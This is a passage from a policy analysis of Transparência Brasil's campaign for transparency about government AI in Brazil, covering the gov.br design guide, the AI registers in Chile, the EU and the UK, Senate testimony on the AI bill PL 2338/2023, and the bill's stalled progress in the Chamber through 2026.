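Open code also reveals less than its supporters sometimes suggest. In September 2020 Spain released the code of its Covid-19 contact tracing app after more than 200 academics called for openness. Some researchers said this was only a first step. At Santa Maria, the code could show how the tool calculated a student's risk of leaving, but not whether the university used the result to offer help or refuse aid. Sakai and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by asking for descriptions, audits and impact reports as well as code.

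### What the federal government has adopted

Gov.br's *Guia de Design de Transparência* (2026) is the federal government's guide to telling people when a digital service uses AI. Designers decide which of five scenarios apply to a service, from chatbots to decisions about someone's rights, and choose from six kinds of notice. Decisions about someone's rights always count as high risk. Before using such a service, people must tick a box confirming that they understand AI is involved. They must also be told the system's criteria and known limits, whether a human reviewed the result, who is responsible and where to contest it.

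Under the guide, a decision is automated if the AI result was its main element, even when an official formally approved it. This is close to the reading of article 20 that Transparência Brasil wanted, but a design guide cannot settle what the LGPD means. The guide's sample notice also states that users have a right to human review under the LGPD, although the veto removed the explicit guarantee.

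The guide meets only a small part of the organisation's demands. It consists of recommendations, and gov.br expressly leaves out explainability, technical audits and which uses to allow. For internal systems, the notices appear on the official's screen, so the person affected may see nothing unless the agency includes the information with its decision. Agencies can set the risk level through a separate ethical impact self-assessment, the closest equivalent here to an algorithmic impact report, but the guide does not require them to publish the result.

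Cavalcante, writing in the CGU's own journal, finds important gaps in accountability for the Brazilian government's use of AI. Public information is also scattered. Santos and colleagues describe the Brazilian AI Observatory (OBIA) as a platform for sector statistics, which help with following trends but not with looking up a particular tool. The judiciary has a national software repository, Git.Jus, that includes AI systems, and the AI bill would create a public database.

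### Registers in Chile, the EU and the UK

The GPAI case studies compared three registers as they stood in autumn 2024, so the counts below are two years old.

| | Chile | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Adolfo Ibáñez University | European Commission | National government |
| Entries | 101 | 1,666, of which 1,342 were AI | 9 |
| Types of information | 17–19 | 46 | 37–72 |
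| Main sources | Press, websites and procurement records | Press, websites, submissions and some interviews | Forms completed by agencies |

Chile's register has broad coverage but little detail, partly because it depends on public sources and volunteers. An earlier study with Chile's Transparency Council used information requests to collect data on 90 systems, only 11 of which had any public information. This supports Transparência Brasil's call for government to publish information proactively as well as answer requests. Cavalcante describes the Council's planned instruction on algorithmic transparency as binding, but the version the Council published in August 2024 consists of recommendations.

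The EU register is much larger, but its staff see its purpose as promoting innovation and do not consider algorithmic transparency one of its goals. One researcher who used it found an entry for an Italian anti-corruption tool that had never gone beyond a pilot. The British entries are far more detailed, but they covered only nine tools, which gave the public a very incomplete picture, even though the government had announced that departments would have to use the standard.

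Brazil would learn most from combining Chile's use of information requests with the British forms, starting with tools that affect benefits, policing and access to services. It would also need to go beyond the three registers, none of which published source code or, according to the case studies, had a field showing whether humans controlled the system. The first question in Transparência Brasil's risk assessment is about human supervision of every decision.

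## The organisation in the debate on Brazil's AI law

Bianca Berti, a senior analyst at Transparência Brasil, testified in the Senate on 2 July 2024, while a committee was revising PL 2338/2023, the bill to regulate AI in Brazil. She presented the organisation's demands for a public database of every AI tool in government and a ban on facial recognition for public security. The Senate passed the bill that December. Two years later the Chamber of Deputies has yet to vote on it, so Brazil has no general law on AI.

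### From principles to levels of risk

The earlier bills consisted mainly of principles. PL 21/2020, by deputy Eduardo Bismarck, had ten articles. It defined AI, listed objectives and principles, and left regulation to the bodies responsible for each sector, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), which summarises the bills then before the Senate.

In 2022 the Senate's president set up a commission of jurists to prepare a new text, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco used much of their draft in PL 2338/2023. His bill had 45 articles and imposed heavier duties on riskier systems. It also gave rights to people affected by AI and provided for a public database of high-risk systems.

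In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to consider its AI bills together. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur responsible for the text, issued a new version on 18 June 2024. Berti told the committee that this version was a great advance on earlier initiatives, whose general principles had not been enough to protect people's rights. She did not name PL 21/2020, but her description fits it.

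### A database of every government tool

Berti spoke by video and had ten minutes. She cited the 2020 survey's figures on the lack of testing for bias and effectiveness, and said that four years later the burden of finding out about government AI still fell on citizens. She spent most of her time on one remedy, the public database in article 39 of the bill (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024).

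She wanted companies to register at least their high-risk tools, with protection for industrial secrets. Government would have to register all its tools, without exception. Each entry would contain:

- the type of technology and its purpose, such as biometric identification or risk analysis;
- the statistical model, such as a simple regression or a decision tree;
- the input data, including the variables used to train and validate the model;
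- the outputs;
- how far the tool supports a decision;
- its accuracy, precision and results in other tests of whether it works.

Most of these items come from the organisation's own assessment framework. Berti added that LAPIN, a Brazilian research group on internet policy, had developed a similar method, and that the exercise was far less daunting than critics claimed.

However, none of the fields on Berti's list specifically covers error rates by race, sex or income, even though her evidence was partly about agencies that had not considered bias. An agency could report high overall accuracy and complete the entry without revealing that its tool worked badly for black people. The database would need a separate field for error rates by group.

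Her demand that government register every AI tool is easier to defend. Under article 12 of the June text, those who develop or deploy a system assess its risk level themselves. If the database held only high-risk tools, an agency's assessment would determine whether the public learned that a tool existed. The regulator could overrule the agency, but only if it knew about the tool.

Article 16 would exclude from the high-risk category "intermediate technologies" that neither influence nor determine a decision. Transparência Brasil itself had questionably classified the Supreme Court's Victor tool as having no role in decisions. If the court did the same, a database of high-risk tools would omit Victor.

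Berti also argued that a full database would help agencies share technology and let the public check whether spending on AI produced results. She said that a lack of transparency necessarily increases inefficiency and corruption, which may often be true, but she offered no evidence that it always does.

Article 40 would create a national system for regulating AI, known as SIA, in which the ANPD would coordinate sector regulators. Berti welcomed this but wanted Brazilian rights groups to have an effective place in the system so that they could monitor how the technology developed. She did not say how many seats or what powers they should have. Paula Guedes, who spoke for Coalizão Direitos na Rede at the same hearing, praised the text for already including a council with civil society members. Both groups wanted civil society to take part, but Berti evidently thought the text did not yet guarantee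 it enough influence.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Berti defended the lists in articles 13 and 14. Article 13 would ban seven kinds of system, including autonomous weapons, universal social scoring by government, and systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to predict crime. Some critics argued that AI was changing too quickly for fixed lists. Berti replied that researchers around the world had already exhaustively studied the harms of the listed technologies. Guedes pointed out that the bill allowed regulators to update the high-risk list.

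Article 14 listed thirteen high-risk uses. The text's wording suggests how it might have applied to some of the government tools in the 2020 catalogue, though it did not classify individual tools.

| High-risk use in article 14 | Tool in the catalogue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing or monitoring students | Santa Maria's dropout tool | High risk |
| Granting, reviewing or withdrawing essential public services | Fraud detection at INSS | High risk if an alert leads to a review of someone's benefit |
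| Helping judicial authorities investigate facts and apply the law | Bem-te-vi and Victor | Unclear, because the article excludes administrative support |
| Supporting medical diagnosis | Maranhão's Covid-19 chatbot | High risk if mistakes could seriously harm patients |
| Searching large datasets for patterns and behavioural profiles in criminal analysis | PalasNET | Probably high risk |

Public bodies would have had extra duties for high-risk systems. Article 22 would have required them to consult the public before using a system that might discriminate, and to record who used it and why. They would also have had to guarantee an explanation and a review by a public official when a decision significantly affected someone. Unlike article 20 of the LGPD, this guarantee also covered decisions that were not "solely" automated, and it expressly required a human reviewer. It would therefore have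 dealt with both of the organisation's complaints about article 20, at least for high-risk systems.

The June text also covered several other recommendations from 2021. High-risk systems would need representative data and an algorithmic impact assessment, and the regulator could order an independent audit. Enforcement would be weaker against government than against companies. The regulator could warn a public body, publicise its violation or suspend its system, but the text did not extend fines to public bodies.

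The two lists overlapped on crime prediction. Article 13 banned predicting crime from people's traits or past behaviour, but article 14 treated predicting offences by profiling individuals as merely high risk when administrative authorities did it during investigations. An agency with a fraud detection tool could have argued that only article 14 applied. Berti defended both lists without mentioning the overlap.

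### Facial recognition

Article 13 would also ban identifying people by their biometric data, such as their faces, at a distance and in real time in places open to the public. But it made four exceptions, which would allow such identification:

- in criminal investigations and trials, if a judge authorised it in advance, there was reasonable evidence against a suspect, no other means would work and the offence was not minor;
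- to find victims of crime or missing people, or to respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety;
- to catch people in the act of committing crimes with a maximum sentence of more than two years, if the police told a judge immediately;
- to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants or other restrictive court orders.

The exception for arrest warrants could have undone much of the ban. To find one wanted person in a crowd, a camera system has to compare everyone's face with a list, and there are always people with outstanding warrants. The text required that the use be proportionate and that an official review the system's inference. Those safeguards could prevent some wrongful arrests, but the system would still scan innocent people's faces.

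Berti said in 2024 that facial recognition for public security should be on the list of banned technologies. In 2021 the organisation had asked for a moratorium on AI in public security until Congress passed a specific law. The later demand covers only one technology, but it is stricter because the ban would not end once such a law passed.

She based the demand on extensive evidence of poor and biased results, racial and gender discrimination, and violations of rights. Relying so heavily on errors is a weakness, because the police could respond by buying a more accurate system. The organisation's older argument, that watching everyone undermines the presumption of innocence, would apply even to a system that made no mistakes.

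Her wording also went beyond live cameras and could cover the Federal Police's PalasNET and AI Desk. As with the 2021 moratorium, limiting the ban to surveillance in public places would fit the organisation's reasoning better.

Earlier in the hearing, Guedes had made the same demand, asking the committee to remove the exceptions for public security and criminal justice, which the coalition opposed through its campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights"). The coalition supported the June text overall. Its other urgent request, on an issue Berti did not raise, was to put credit scoring back on the high-risk list, because access to credit affects many other rights. Guedes did not discuss the database.

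### Objections from industry and computer science

Jean Paul Neumann spoke for Assespro, a federation of information technology companies with about 3,000 members. He called the bill dense, complex and expensive, and said that existing laws, including the LGPD and the consumer code, already reduced the risks. He wanted a law of general principles instead. He predicted that governance for some systems would cost far more than the AI project itself, which large companies could afford but small ones could not.

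Neumann gave no estimate to support this prediction. Guedes had already cited a European Commission study of the EU's AI law, which estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would count as high risk. According to Guedes, the extra costs for those systems would be almost nothing in sectors that already had similar obligations, and 5 to 10 per cent elsewhere. These figures are only a rough guide to Brazil, but they suggest that what Neumann predicted would be unusual. The June text also required regulators to set different criteria for small firms and startups.

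Neumann made a stronger point about suppliers. He guessed that more than 90 per cent of the models Brazilian developers use come from third parties, mostly abroad. A small company that builds a service on someone else's model may have no way of knowing what data its supplier used.

Wagner Meira Júnior, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, thought the text had improved greatly but doubted that parts of it would work. He said AI systems change constantly, sometimes with new versions every day, and asked which version a developer's ten-year guarantee under article 32 would apply to. He also warned that human supervision and repeated impact assessments could cost more than running the system.

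Meira's other concern was that explanation can conflict with privacy and intellectual property. The bill protected intellectual property wherever it mentioned explainability, but he said it did not specify what counted as intellectual property. A detailed account of how a system weighs information could reveal what makes the system valuable. People also differ in education and background, so an explanation that satisfies one person may mean nothing to another.

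Berti spoke after both men but did not address them by name. She dismissed complaints about bureaucracy as an excuse from people who do not want to be accountable, citing members of Congress whose budget amendments the public cannot trace. She may be right about some critics, but her argument does not resolve the problem for a small company that cannot afford a specialist.

Her better answer was that developers already explain their products to potential buyers and investors, so they should be able to explain them to the people the products affect. This argument works well for the database, because a company that sells a tool to a ministry should already be able to describe the tool's purpose, inputs, outputs and performance without publishing the code. Frequent updates are not a serious obstacle either, because agencies could revise an entry only when one of those features changed.

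The argument is less convincing for individual decisions. A buyer wants to know whether a system works in general, but someone who has lost a benefit wants to know why it flagged their case. Developers can also show buyers confidential information under a contract, which they cannot do with the public. And a developer that can explain its product to buyers may still lack information about a supplier's model.

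Berti accepted industrial secrecy for the private sector but allowed no exceptions for government. She did not say what should happen when government buys a tool from a company that claims its details are secret. The simplest solution would be for the contract to require the information needed for the database, so that companies know before they bid what the agency will publish. This would also put most of the work on agencies and their suppliers, and much less on the small private firms Neumann was worried about.

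### How the June text compared with her demands

Several provisions came close to what Berti wanted, but often with narrower coverage.

| Berti's demand | Text of 18 June 2024 | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Information on every government tool | Article 22 required public bodies to publish preliminary risk assessments, whatever the level of risk | The article's opening words referred only to high-risk systems |
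| Minimum information about each tool | Article 23 told the federal executive to set minimum transparency standards | It named no fields, and the standards covered only federal bodies |
| Explanations for people affected | Article 22 guaranteed an explanation and human review | The guarantee covered only high-risk systems |
| Lists of banned and high-risk uses | Articles 13 and 14 contained them | The lists overlapped on crime prediction |
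| A ban on facial recognition for public security | Article 13 banned real-time identification in public places | It had four exceptions and did not cover recorded images |

The contradiction in article 22 mattered most for the organisation's main demand, because if the opening words prevailed, agencies would not have to disclose any tool they rated as low risk. Under article 67, government should seek to practise active transparency about its use of AI, especially in decisions, but this was closer to a goal than an enforceable duty.

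The June text changed before the Senate passed the bill. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill's progress, shows that Gomes presented a revised report two days after Berti's testimony and made further revisions in November and December. By then senators had proposed almost 200 amendments, and many organisations wanted similar changes, so the timing alone is no reason to credit Transparência Brasil with any of the changes.

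### From the Senate to the Chamber

The committee approved the bill on 5 December 2024, after a deal between government and opposition. The main dispute was over passages on disinformation and the integrity of information, a subject Berti had not raised. Gomes removed some passages to secure the deal. Brasil de Fato (2024), a Brazilian news outlet, reported that the text still classified systems by level of risk when the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Four senators recorded their opposition. The Senate shelved PL 21/2020 the same day and sent the new bill to the Chamber in March 2025.

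A special committee of the Chamber held 12 public hearings on the bill between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote and said that the bill could advance only after talks with the Senate, according to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026). The Senate's agreement matters because senators would have to consider any changes the Chamber made. The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, so the Chamber had no settled version of the database or the ban on facial recognition.

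In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, according to Caldero (2026) in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. In early December, the Chamber passed a separate technology bill on competition between digital platforms, which Vilanova (2026) describes in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil*.

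Two other bills could affect what Transparência Brasil asked for. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) reported in May that the federal government had proposed a separate bill to create SIA. If so, that bill might settle the question of civil society seats. The newspaper's report should be read with some caution, because it also describes the Senate's vote as unanimous, which the official record contradicts. The other bill, PL 846/2026, would set rules for the governance of AI in the public sector, the area that Transparência Brasil surveyed in 2020.
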